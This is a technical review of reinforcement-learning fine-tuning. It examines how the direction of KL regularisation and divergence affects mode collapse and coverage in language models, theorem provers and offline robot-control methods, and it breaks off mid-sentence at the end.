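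Language models are far more flexible than a single Gaussian. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if training reaches the optimum, a sufficiently flexible model reproduces every peak of the target, whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimises. The direction matters when the model cannot represent the target or when training stops early.

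### When the target is already narrow

A mode-covering fit will still lack variety if the target distribution is narrow. The target multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Take two essays that the reference policy writes equally often, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9. At β = 0.02, the target produces the better one e⁵ ≈ 148 times as often. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor exceeds 10⁴³, so even a policy that matched the target perfectly would almost never write the other essay.

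With rewards of 0 and 1, correct answers keep the same odds relative to one another as under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. This is stricter than requiring the target to keep the reference policy's variety. The exact target keeps that variety and solves each solvable problem at least as often as the reference. So if a model trained on 0/1 rewards solves fewer problems than its reference when both get many attempts, the exact target cannot be the cause.

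Their remedy changes the target so that it favours rare good answers. Every answer above a quality threshold receives the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\mu(z)-\log\mu(y)\big)$$

where z is a good answer that the reference already finds likely. In the four-answer example of the previous section, with β = 0.5, the reward of the rare method rises from 1 to 2.10. The target then gives the common and the rare method a probability of 0.30 each, where the ordinary target gives them 0.41 and 0.045. This goes beyond what exponential weights on a 0/1 reward can do, and GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and variety with it in both language models and models that design molecules. But the bonus only takes effect once the rare answer turns up in a sample.

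### Rare answers that never reach the data

In practice, imitation fits the network to a finite set of samples from the reference, so it covers the peaks in those samples but may miss some of π*'s. An answer with probability 0.01 under the reference is absent from 64 samples 53% of the time. Training then raises the probability of the answers that appeared and lowers the probability of the missing one.

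The loss of rare methods grows over repeated rounds even when reward doesn't favor any method. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, 99% of the time by a common method and 1% of the time by a rare one. Each round it trains on 64 of its own solutions and reproduces their proportions exactly. Both methods earn the same reward, so the exact target never changes. But the probability that the rare method has vanished is 53% after one round, 66% after two and about 74% after three. Geneticists call this process drift. In the long run one method takes over completely, and the rare one does so only 1% of the time.

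Larger batches slow the process considerably. With 1,000 samples, the chance of losing the rare method in the first round is about one in 23,000. A neural network also doesn't copy sample proportions exactly. It leaves some probability on answers it hasn't seen, and a method that disappears from the samples for one problem may survive because other problems use it. The calculation therefore probably overstates the loss of rare methods in lightly trained networks, but it explains why a mode-covering loss function doesn't guarantee variety after several rounds.

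The narrowing also compounds if each round takes the latest policy as its reference. After two such rounds, the factor of 148 for a reward gap of 0.1 becomes about 22,000.

### Why policy gradients tend to narrow more

As shown in the derivation of the target, expected reward minus the KL penalty equals a constant minus β times KL(π‖π*). Maximising the penalised reward within any family of models therefore minimises the reverse KL to the target, as Korbak and colleagues showed in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty and reward-weighted imitation thus share a target, but the first minimises the reverse KL and the second minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

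*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out what this implies when rewards are 0 or 1. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores the same, including one that repeats a single answer forever. With a penalty, the optimal policy approaches the filtered distribution, which is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, as β shrinks. But the reverse KL to the filtered distribution is infinite for any ordinary language model, because such models give wrong answers some probability. The forward KL is finite, so imitation can target the filtered distribution directly, while a policy gradient has to target a softened version of it.

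When β is small, differences in success rate outweigh everything else. For two policies π and π′ with success rates $\rho$ and $\rho'$, the gap in penalised reward is

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=(\rho'-\rho)-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)\big]$$

Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in almost the same proportions as the reference does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. With Dymetman's numbers, the second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

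The filtered distribution beats both at small β, so this ranking would do no harm if the network could match that distribution. Dymetman argues that language models usually can't. A model can memorise one correct answer by learning the right next word at each position, but to reproduce the whole filtered distribution, it must coordinate its choices at every branching point. For some simple checkers, no model that writes word by word can match the filtered distribution.

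In a small experiment, Dymetman computed everything exactly by listing all 27 strings of three symbols from {0, 1, 2}. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, and the reference is right about 35% of the time. The trained model conditions only on the previous symbol, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, penalised training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct strings other than 000, 111 and 222 hold about 49% of the filtered distribution.

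The best forward fit within the same family kept much more variety but produced a correct string only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference. This error corresponds to steering into the obstacle, because each neighbouring pair of symbols occurs in some correct string but the combination is usually wrong. If the filtered distribution gave all nine correct strings equal probability, the forward fit would be uniform over all 27 strings.

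Direction explains only part of the narrowing, and some of it comes from the path that training takes. When Dymetman let the model see both previous symbols, so that it could represent the filtered distribution, penalised training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents collapse in large language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

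### Testing the range of divergences on a theorem prover

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), including Dymetman, tested these ideas most directly in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A theorem usually has many valid proofs and the checker scores each attempt 0 or 1, so variety is useful and easy to score.

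Their target is the filtered distribution, and they prove that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward KL to it. The proof uses the same step that turned the general target into a weighted training loss. They rewrite an average over the target as an average over the reference policy's samples, with equal weight on the correct answers and zero weight on the rest. Minimising the resulting loss is ordinary supervised training on the samples that passed the check.

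Kruszewski and colleagues then built a method that can use any divergence between the forward and the reverse KL. It relies on the α-divergence:

$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta,\pi^*)=\frac{1-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi^*(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

This divergence approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. During training, the method samples proofs from the current model and gives each one the score (π*/π_θ)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10 for stability. It then subtracts the average score of the other samples for the same problem and applies a policy-gradient update. The table gives the scores for three kinds of proof before that subtraction.

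| α | Correct, four times too rare in the model | Correct, four times too common | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −1 |

At α = 0, a correct proof gets the largest reward when the current model gives it little probability. At α = 0.999, all correct proofs get nearly the same reward, so the method no longer favours rare ones and behaves like plain reward maximisation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar correction, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. According to the paper, maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and a KL penalty only counteracts it.

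Protecting rare answers can mean accepting more wrong ones. Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the filtered distribution puts half of its probability on each of the two correct ones. The forward KL ranks a policy that is balanced between the correct answers but wrong 34% of the time above one that heavily favors one correct answer but is wrong only 10% of the time. At α = 0.5, the second policy already ranks higher.

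### What happened to coverage

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on examples of Lean code. Kruszewski and colleagues held out 200 of the dataset's 10,000 solvable Lean problems for testing. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 sampled proofs per step. They then sampled 256 proofs per test problem from every model, so pass@256 is the share of the 200 problems that a model solved at least once. The last column uses entropy to measure the variety of lemmas in the proofs.

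| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Problems solved | Lemma variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 | 3.23 |
| GRPO, direct pass@k objective | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 | 4.27 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 169 | 2.92 |
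| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 163 | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 162 | 2.54 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 173 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 167 | 2.69 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 | 2.54 |

GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt by almost 15 points, but the trained model solved 11 fewer problems overall, and the base model had overtaken it by the time each problem was given 16 attempts. At low α, the model gained only six or seven points on single attempts and kept its coverage. Between those extremes, single-attempt accuracy rose and coverage generally fell as α increased.

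The changes on individual problems explain the trade-off. GRPO and α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy (at least 80% of attempts succeeded). They also made a number of hard problems unsolvable, meaning that none of the 256 attempts succeeded. Setting α = 0.25 or using GRPO with a strong KL penalty each made only three problems unsolvable.

If the α = 0.25 model lost three problems and still finished four ahead, it must have solved seven that the base model missed in 256 attempts. These seven are weak candidates for new capabilities under the budget-based definition. The base model would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time on a problem that it solves once in 500 attempts on average, so a second batch from it would probably gain and lose a few problems too. If chance alone decided each change, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the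 time. Neighbouring settings can also differ by more than four problems. Coverage was 84.5% at α = 0.95, 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97. The four-problem lead over the base model is therefore not convincing, although the broad trend across α is.

Kruszewski and colleagues also checked whether the trained models wrote proofs that the base model would be unlikely to write. For one test problem, they drew 16 solutions from each model and computed their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, per word or word fragment. The solutions from every trained model were already highly probable under the base model, and GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times. This fits sharpening, but a single problem is weak evidence. The seven newly solved problems would have been a better test, because those are where an unfamiliar proof might have appeared.

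They conclude that reinforcement learning with a checker amplifies behaviours already present in the base model and does not create fundamentally new capabilities. But the experiment left little room for a different result, because the base model already solved 173 of the 200 test problems and a new capability could show only on the other 27. The training problems also came from the same collection as the test problems.

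### How far the Lean result reaches

The experiment holds the model, the data and the filtered target fixed across the α settings, so it is good evidence that the choice of divergence affects how much variety remains. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one base model and one kind of task.

It also leaves open why the divergence matters. The filtered target is always right, but the run at α = 0 reached only 61.8%, far from its target. For GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), the exact solution would raise a problem's success rate from 1% to 99.6%, but the run averaged 60.7%. That run also kept its coverage about as well as the forward KL did, despite using the reverse KL. Some of the surviving variety may reflect how little these models had changed. Comparing methods with similar accuracy is fairer, and the differences there are smaller. The α = 0.9 run and GRPO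 with a bonus for unlikely proofs both solved 172 problems, with single-attempt scores of 67.0% and 67.7%. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to separate the effect of the path from that of the final optimum, but leave that for later work.

The result is only indirect evidence about weighted imitation, because the Lean test did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning itself. The α = 0 method minimises the same divergence but draws fresh proofs from the current model and gives wrong proofs negative scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reuses a fixed pool of proofs and, as the paper notes, can overfit to it. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy drop quickly under imitation in their mathematics experiments, so the coverage at α = 0 probably overestimates the coverage of plain imitation over several rounds.

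### Using the forward KL as a penalty

The forward direction can also enter training as a penalty towards the reference policy, KL(μ‖π). This is neither the usual constraint nor the projection, though it is easy to confuse with both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reward minus this penalty has a different solution from the exponential one:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\mu(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

The constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximising this objective is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target, so it doesn't automatically cover every good answer. Correct answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. However, the penalty stays finite when the policy does something the reference never does, so the optimum can include high-reward behaviour outside the reference's support. Whether behaviour with zero probability under the reference must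 stay at zero therefore depends on the direction of the constraint. In practice, training would still have to find such behaviour before it could reward it.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of this kind with language models. The researchers let the model attempt each training problem eight times, then separated the problems it almost always solved from the rest. They trained it on the harder set by policy gradient with no penalty. On the easier set, they trained it only to stay close to the reference in forward KL, using correct answers sampled from the reference before training began. Training on the easier set therefore amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on problems the model has already mastered. It has no reward term to mix with the divergence, so GX-Chen and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it.

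They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, with Bird as the target benchmark. Spider tests queries on other databases, and the last column gives the average score on six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Bird, one answer (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) | Mathematics, several attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
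| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On Bird, the direction of the penalty made no real difference, and both versions solved fewer problems in 16 attempts than the base model. But on tasks outside the training set, the forward version preserved skills that the other methods damaged. Li and colleagues also tried divergences between the two directions, and pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as the divergence moved towards the forward KL.

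Their most favourable result for coverage came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model trained on mathematics. Its average over seven tests, with several attempts per problem, rose from 65.39% to 67.71% with GRPO and to 70.39% with the forward penalty, but its pass@64 on the 2025 AIME fell from 56.7% to 50.0%. Llama's average on the same tests fell with every method, though with the forward penalty it fell only from 55.06% to 54.44%. Rehearsing old solutions can therefore reduce forgetting while a policy gradient trains the model on harder problems, but tests with 64 or fewer attempts per problem cannot distinguish new capabilities from solutions the base model already produced rarely.

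Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead apply the idea behind forward KL within each batch of answers to the same prompt. They give every answer in the batch a share proportional to its exponentiated reward and add a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative probabilities towards those shares. The term is a squared difference rather than the forward KL itself, whose gradient can explode when a probability gets close to zero. On a set of hard optimisation problems, the method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. The extra term can preserve a rare approach only if that approach appears in the sampled batch.

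## Simulated robot control: weighted imitation against value gradients

A dataset can contain every step of a solution, spread across different attempts, without containing the complete solution. This case gives weighted imitation its best chance of producing something new from fixed data. Researchers have studied it mostly in offline reinforcement learning, where a robot policy learns only from recorded runs.

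### Joining parts of logged paths

Suppose a dataset holds three runs through a maze. The first starts at A, passes a junction J and ends in a dead end, with reward 0. The second starts at B, passes J and reaches the goal, with reward 1. The third starts at A and turns off before J, with reward 0.2. The best route from A goes through J to the goal, but no run in the dataset follows it.

If each step is weighted by the return of its whole run, the policy doesn't learn this route. The step from A towards J comes from a run that earned 0, and the turn-off comes from a run that earned 0.2, so the policy learns to turn off. A learned value function combines information from all the runs that passed through J, so the step from A to J gets credit for what the second run did after J. Weighted imitation can then copy the first half of the route from one run and the second half from another.

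Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a common way to learn such values. As Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, describe it, IQL fits two functions using logged actions only. Q(s, a), the value of an action, is fitted to the immediate reward plus the discounted value V(s′) of the next state. V(s) is fitted to the Q-values of the logged actions in s with a lopsided squared error:

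$$\ell_\tau(x)=\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(x<0)\right|x^2,\qquad x=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With τ above 0.5, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so V(s) moves towards the value of the best logged action. At J the two logged exits are worth 0 and 1, which gives V(J) = τ. With τ = 0.9 and no discounting, the step from A to J is worth 0.9, above the 0.2 for turning off. IQL never uses the value of an action outside the data, where errors in Q can make a bad action look good.

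The method works less well when good exits are rare. If only one logged exit in 100 leads from J to the goal, V(J) drops to 0.08 at τ = 0.9, and the policy turns off at A again. Raising τ to 0.99 increases V(J) to 0.5.

Whether the joined route counts as a new capability depends on its length. A policy that imitates all three runs without weights picks its action from the current state alone, so it already takes the joined route a quarter of the time. Weighting only makes it take that route more often. But suppose a route has ten junctions, and the right exit makes up a tenth of the logged actions at each junction. Plain imitation would complete the route once in ten billion attempts. If weighting raises the probability of the right exit to 90% at each junction, the policy completes the route 35% of the time. That is a new capability under the budget-based definition, and it needs no fresh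 samples. It is also consistent with the theorem about support, because plain imitation already gave every action on the route a positive probability.

Real robots move through a continuous space, where two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state, as Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that learned values were fairly accurate near the data, but that the imitating policy produced too narrow a range of actions to include the best one. To widen that range, they made the policy behave similarly in nearby states.

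Language models resemble the maze even less. Their state includes all the text so far, so two answers that reach the same intermediate result in different words are in different states, and the network can join parts of them only by generalising. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also usually weights a whole response by its final reward, and that kind of weighting fails in the maze.

### Three ways to use the same value function

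A value function only scores actions, so a second step has to turn it into a policy. In 2024, Park and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The first was advantage-weighted regression. The second, a value-gradient method called DDPG+BC, moves the policy's action in the direction that raises Q, with a penalty for straying from the logged actions. The third samples several actions from a policy trained by plain imitation and executes the one with the highest Q.

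They used eight environments with two value-learning methods each, and trained the value function first so that the choice of policy method could not affect it. They varied the amount of data separately for the value function and the policy, and arranged the scores in grids that they call data-scaling matrices. The study took 15,488 training runs. The table gives selected scores, each averaged over a whole grid and eight random seeds. SARSA and CRL are other ways of learning values.

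| Environment and value method | Weighted regression | Value gradient | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-cheetah, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| gc-antmaze-large, CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| antmaze-large, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d4rl-hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

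The value gradient matched or beat weighted regression in 15 of the 16 settings. The gaps were largest on the two exorl tasks, whose data come from agents that explored without being given a task. The two methods tied on d4rl-hopper with IQL, and every method failed on antmaze-large with SARSA. Weighted regression did better only on gc-roboverse with IQL, where a robot arm rearranges objects using camera images, and its lead was small.

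In the grids, weighted regression always benefited from more policy data but often gained little from a better value function. On exorl-walker, even a temperature of β = 0.01 did not produce a strong policy. Park and colleagues advise against ever using value-weighted imitation, though they tested only continuous actions and say the advice may not hold for discrete ones. Language models output discrete words, so a training method cannot follow the value gradient in small steps from one word to the next.

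They offer three explanations for the gap.

### Actions confined to the data

According to the first explanation, weighted imitation can only produce actions inside the convex hull of the logged ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For steering angles of 30° left and 30° right, the hull is every angle from one to the other. A value gradient can move the action outside the hull, because it keeps changing the action as long as Q rises.

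This explanation is roughly right for Gaussian policies. If the policy is flexible enough across states, its best-fitting mean in each state is a weighted average of the actions logged there, although noise can still push sampled actions outside the convex hull of those logged actions. Park and colleagues plotted actions on exorl-walker and found that weighted regression produced actions clustered near the centre, while the value gradient produced more spread-out ones. The plot is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the actions outside the hull earned the extra reward.

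Diffusion and flow policies are more expressive. They turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps, so they can represent action distributions with several separate peaks. If such a policy fit the weighted data exactly, it would produce only logged actions, which is a tighter limit than the hull. In the steering example, it would never drive straight ahead.

A trained network can depart from the exact fit. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) marked out a region meant to contain 95% of a plain imitation policy's actions. About 6.8% of that policy's own actions fell outside it, compared with 31.3% for advantage-weighted regression and 16.8% for a method that maximises value directly. They attribute the departures to errors in the learned values, which draw the policy towards actions that are worse than estimated.

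The measurement counts against the assumption that weighting always keeps a policy closer to common behaviour than value maximisation does. It doesn't refute the convex-hull claim, because an action can be rare and still be in the data. Exact reweighting would raise the share of outside actions from 6.8% to 31.3% if they had an advantage 1.8β higher than the rest.

Weighted regression can also teach a policy actions outside the dataset if its targets change. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) searches for a better action within a small distance of each logged one, then trains the policy on the improved actions by weighted regression. The search radius is larger around poor actions than around good ones. The loss is still weighted imitation, but the policy now imitates actions that aren't in the dataset, and the information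 about them comes from the value function.

### Few effective samples

The second explanation concerns the spread of the weights. A sample with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². A standard measure of how many equally weighted samples a batch is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A batch of 256 with one weight of e¹⁰ and 255 weights of e² has an effective sample size of only 1.2. Capping the weights at 20, as Peng and colleagues did, raises this to 253, but the best action then has less than three times the weight of each of the others.

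Park and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation. On gc-antmaze-large with the smallest dataset, of 100,000 transitions, strongly weighted regression overfitted badly. Its training loss kept improving while its held-out loss got worse. Overfitting helps explain why the method does poorly with little data, but it is a less obvious explanation for exorl-walker, where the full dataset has 10 million transitions.

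Most language-model work uses weights of 0 and 1, so every sample that passes the check counts equally and the effective sample size is the number of passes. That number is still small on hard tasks, but no single success can outweigh the others.

### Weights that are never negative

Exponential weights are always positive, so making any logged action more likely improves the training objective, even if the action is bad. This is harmless if the data contain several actions for the same state, because their probabilities must sum to one and raising the heavily weighted actions lowers the rest. In continuous control, though, each exact state usually appears once, with one action. That state then contributes w log π(a|s) to the objective, and the best fit puts all the probability near the logged action whatever the value of w. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise the whole dataset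 and imitate it as if the actions were unweighted.

Park and colleagues argue for this third explanation but do not measure its effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) provides some indirect support. Zhou and Levine found that policies that take the desired advantage as an extra input often ignore it. Raising the desired advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as changing the random noise did. When they trained with additional actions for each state, sampled from an imitation policy and scored by the value function, the policies responded more strongly to the desired advantage and performed better. Having only one action per state therefore seems to hurt performance, at least for this type of policy.

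Language-model training usually samples many responses to the same prompt, so good and bad responses do compete for probability. A bad response loses probability if its weight is positive but below the prompt's average, so the argument about positive weights applies only partly to language models.

### What later comparisons changed

At first, weighting still seemed to do worse than value gradients when policies were more expressive. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) trained flow policies with both methods on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. On the large maze for a four-legged robot, weighting scored 6 and the paper's value-gradient method scored 79. The gap was smaller on a task with a single cube, at 81 against 96. However, each value function learned partly from its own policy's actions, so a poor policy could also make the value estimates worse.

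*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on nine OGBench tasks, using a shared IQL value function. On every task, Gaussian weighted regression matched or beat the same kind of value-gradient method that had won in 2024, with an average score of 21.3 against 2.4. The expressive versions had nearly equal averages, 27.8 for weighting and 27.1 for flow Q-learning. In the large maze they scored 15.0 and 19.2, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 73 in the earlier paper. The comparison used only four seeds and the scores varied widely, so results on individual tasks are weak evidence, but the overall results cast doubt on the advice never to use weighting.

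The newest evidence again leans towards value gradients on hard tasks. Zhou and Levine also used the same IQL value function across methods, testing them on 26 tasks with ten seeds. They report that methods based on supervised learning, including weighted imitation, did poorly compared with the stronger value-gradient methods, especially on long manipulation tasks. The better approach seems to depend on the task, the data and the particular value-gradient method.

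Their own method, Advantage Guidance, outperformed both groups. It trains by supervised learning on actions labelled with their advantage. When it generates an action, it compares the policy's predictions for a high and a low advantage and shifts the action along the difference. In theory this samples from the same target distribution as weighted imitation, so the weakness of weighting probably lies in how it fits the target, not in the target itself. The added actions partly confound the comparison, because they give Advantage Guidance more information from the value function than the logged actions alone provide.

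Choosing among samples shows even more clearly how much the reference policy can already do. Lin and colleagues trained a flow policy by plain imitation, froze it, and used a value function to pick the best of several proposed actions at each step. On a task with two cubes, the policy succeeded in 5.3% of attempts with one proposal per step, 69.3% with two and 77.1% with four. Picking at random from 32 proposals gave only 6.7%, so the gain came from using the value function to choose. Across 30 tasks, selecting actions with IQL values averaged 68.5%, against 47.9% for a policy trained together with the same kind of value function.

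The selected actions all came from the imitation policy, but small improvements at each step compounded into a large change over the whole task, as in the maze with ten junctions. On the first task of a puzzle environment, success rose from 0% to 93%. This may be a new capability, but the 0% is rounded, so we can't tell how many attempts the imitation policy would need for its first success. More proposals did not always help. With 32 per step, success on the two-cube task fell to 62.4%, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a bad action that the value function overrates.

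### RECAP and real robots

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, applied these ideas to real robots. Its method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. It then attempts a task on the robots, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and the next round of training uses the results. Each round starts again from the pretrained model to limit drift.

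RECAP conditions on the advantage instead of weighting by it. A value function predicts how long the task will still take, with a large penalty for failure. If an action's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold ε, the training example carries the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". All the data stay in training at full weight, and in use the model always receives the positive label. Frans and colleagues supplied the theory behind this. With exact labels and a perfect fit, the resulting policy is

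$$\pi(a|s,\text{positive})\;\propto\;\mu(a|s)\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[A(s,a)>\varepsilon\right]$$

This is also the target of an advantage filter, so in theory conditioning is no better than filtering at producing unseen actions. In practice, conditioning has the benefit of also training the network on poor actions, which filtering discards and exponential weighting gives almost no weight.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data for both. Robots trained with weighted regression had a reasonable success rate but were much slower, so they had fewer successes per hour. However, RECAP started from a model pretrained with advantage labels, while the weighted version started from one pretrained without them, so the difference in pretraining may explain part of the gap.

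Compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. There is less independent evidence. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its own method with RECAP's learning step, which it had to rebuild because the official code was not available, and concluded that neither method had been shown to dominate.

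Some of the improvement came from human corrections. During data collection, an expert could take control of the robot and show it a better action, which RECAP labelled positive whatever the value function estimated. Corrections could therefore introduce actions that the policy would almost never have produced. Amin and colleagues say that they help with large mistakes and with exploration. For box assembly, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions, so the gains there don't show what a policy can learn from its own behaviour alone.

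Two tests left out the corrections. In T-shirt folding, successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts each. The success rate had passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. In the other test, the shirts were laid out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold them with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, the robot folded them correctly 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that a robot can remove a fault by learning from its own attempts. It fits sharpening better than a new capability, because the earlier policy sometimes folded the shirts correctly.

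## Outside rewards compared with the model's own confidence

In the robot experiments, the reward came from outside the policy, either from a simulator or from people who judged each attempt. Researchers can also train a language model on its own answers, using its confidence in each answer as the reward. If this worked as well as training on checked answers, the outside reward would add no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

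The word "sharpening" covers both kinds of training. So far it has meant raising the probability of successes that the reference policy μ already produces, as the target μ·exp(r/β) does. Likelihood sharpening concentrates the model on whatever it already rates as likely, correct or not. Its target is the powered distribution:

$$\pi_\alpha(y|x)=\frac{\mu(y|x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\mu(y'|x)^\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

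Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the reward-weighted imitation target, μ·exp(r/β), equals the power-sampling target, μ^α, when the reward r is β(α − 1) log μ(y|x). Power sampling therefore has the same exact solution as reward-weighted imitation with the model's own log-probability in place of the outside reward.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

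Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.4. Raising these probabilities to the power α = 2 and renormalizing lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.31, and α = 4 lowers it to 0.16. An outside reward of 1 for the correct answer, with β = 0.5, raises it to 0.83. Powering multiplies the log odds between the two answers by α, so the more likely answer always becomes even more likely. The outside reward adds 1/β to the log odds of the correct answer, which can make it the more likely answer.

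Powering helps when the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all the wrong answers combined. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, the model is right 30% of the time, and powering with α = 4 raises this to 92%.

Both effects can occur on the same problem. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.40, and thirty others have 0.01 each. Sharpening with α = 2 raises the correct answer to 0.36 and the leading wrong one to 0.63. This makes a single attempt more likely to succeed but a majority vote over many attempts more likely to fail. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports this pattern for power sampling, which raised the total probability of correct answers while reducing their margin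 over the alternatives.

The model assigns probabilities to whole responses, and many responses can end in the same answer. If ten differently worded solutions, each with probability 0.06, reach the correct answer and a single response with probability 0.4 reaches a wrong one, the model is right 60% of the time. Raising each response's probability to the power α = 2 and renormalizing cuts this to 18%.

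*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that concentrating probability on answers a model already gives cannot, on average, correct the model on a prompt where its most common answer is wrong, or produce correct samples where there were none. This argument does not account for transfer between prompts, however, and the paper's method, which trains on the model's majority answers without labels, raised pass@32 on the 2025 AIME by 16.7 points.

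### The argument for improving without outside reward

Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it may make the information it already has easier to use. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that computing the probability of a given response is computationally easy, while finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. If more likely responses tend to be better, training can do the search once and store the result in the model's parameters.

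Their main method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability, and fine-tunes the model on it. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the checker replaced by the model's own likelihood. It can work only if the likeliest response, y*(x), turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues express this condition through a coverage coefficient:

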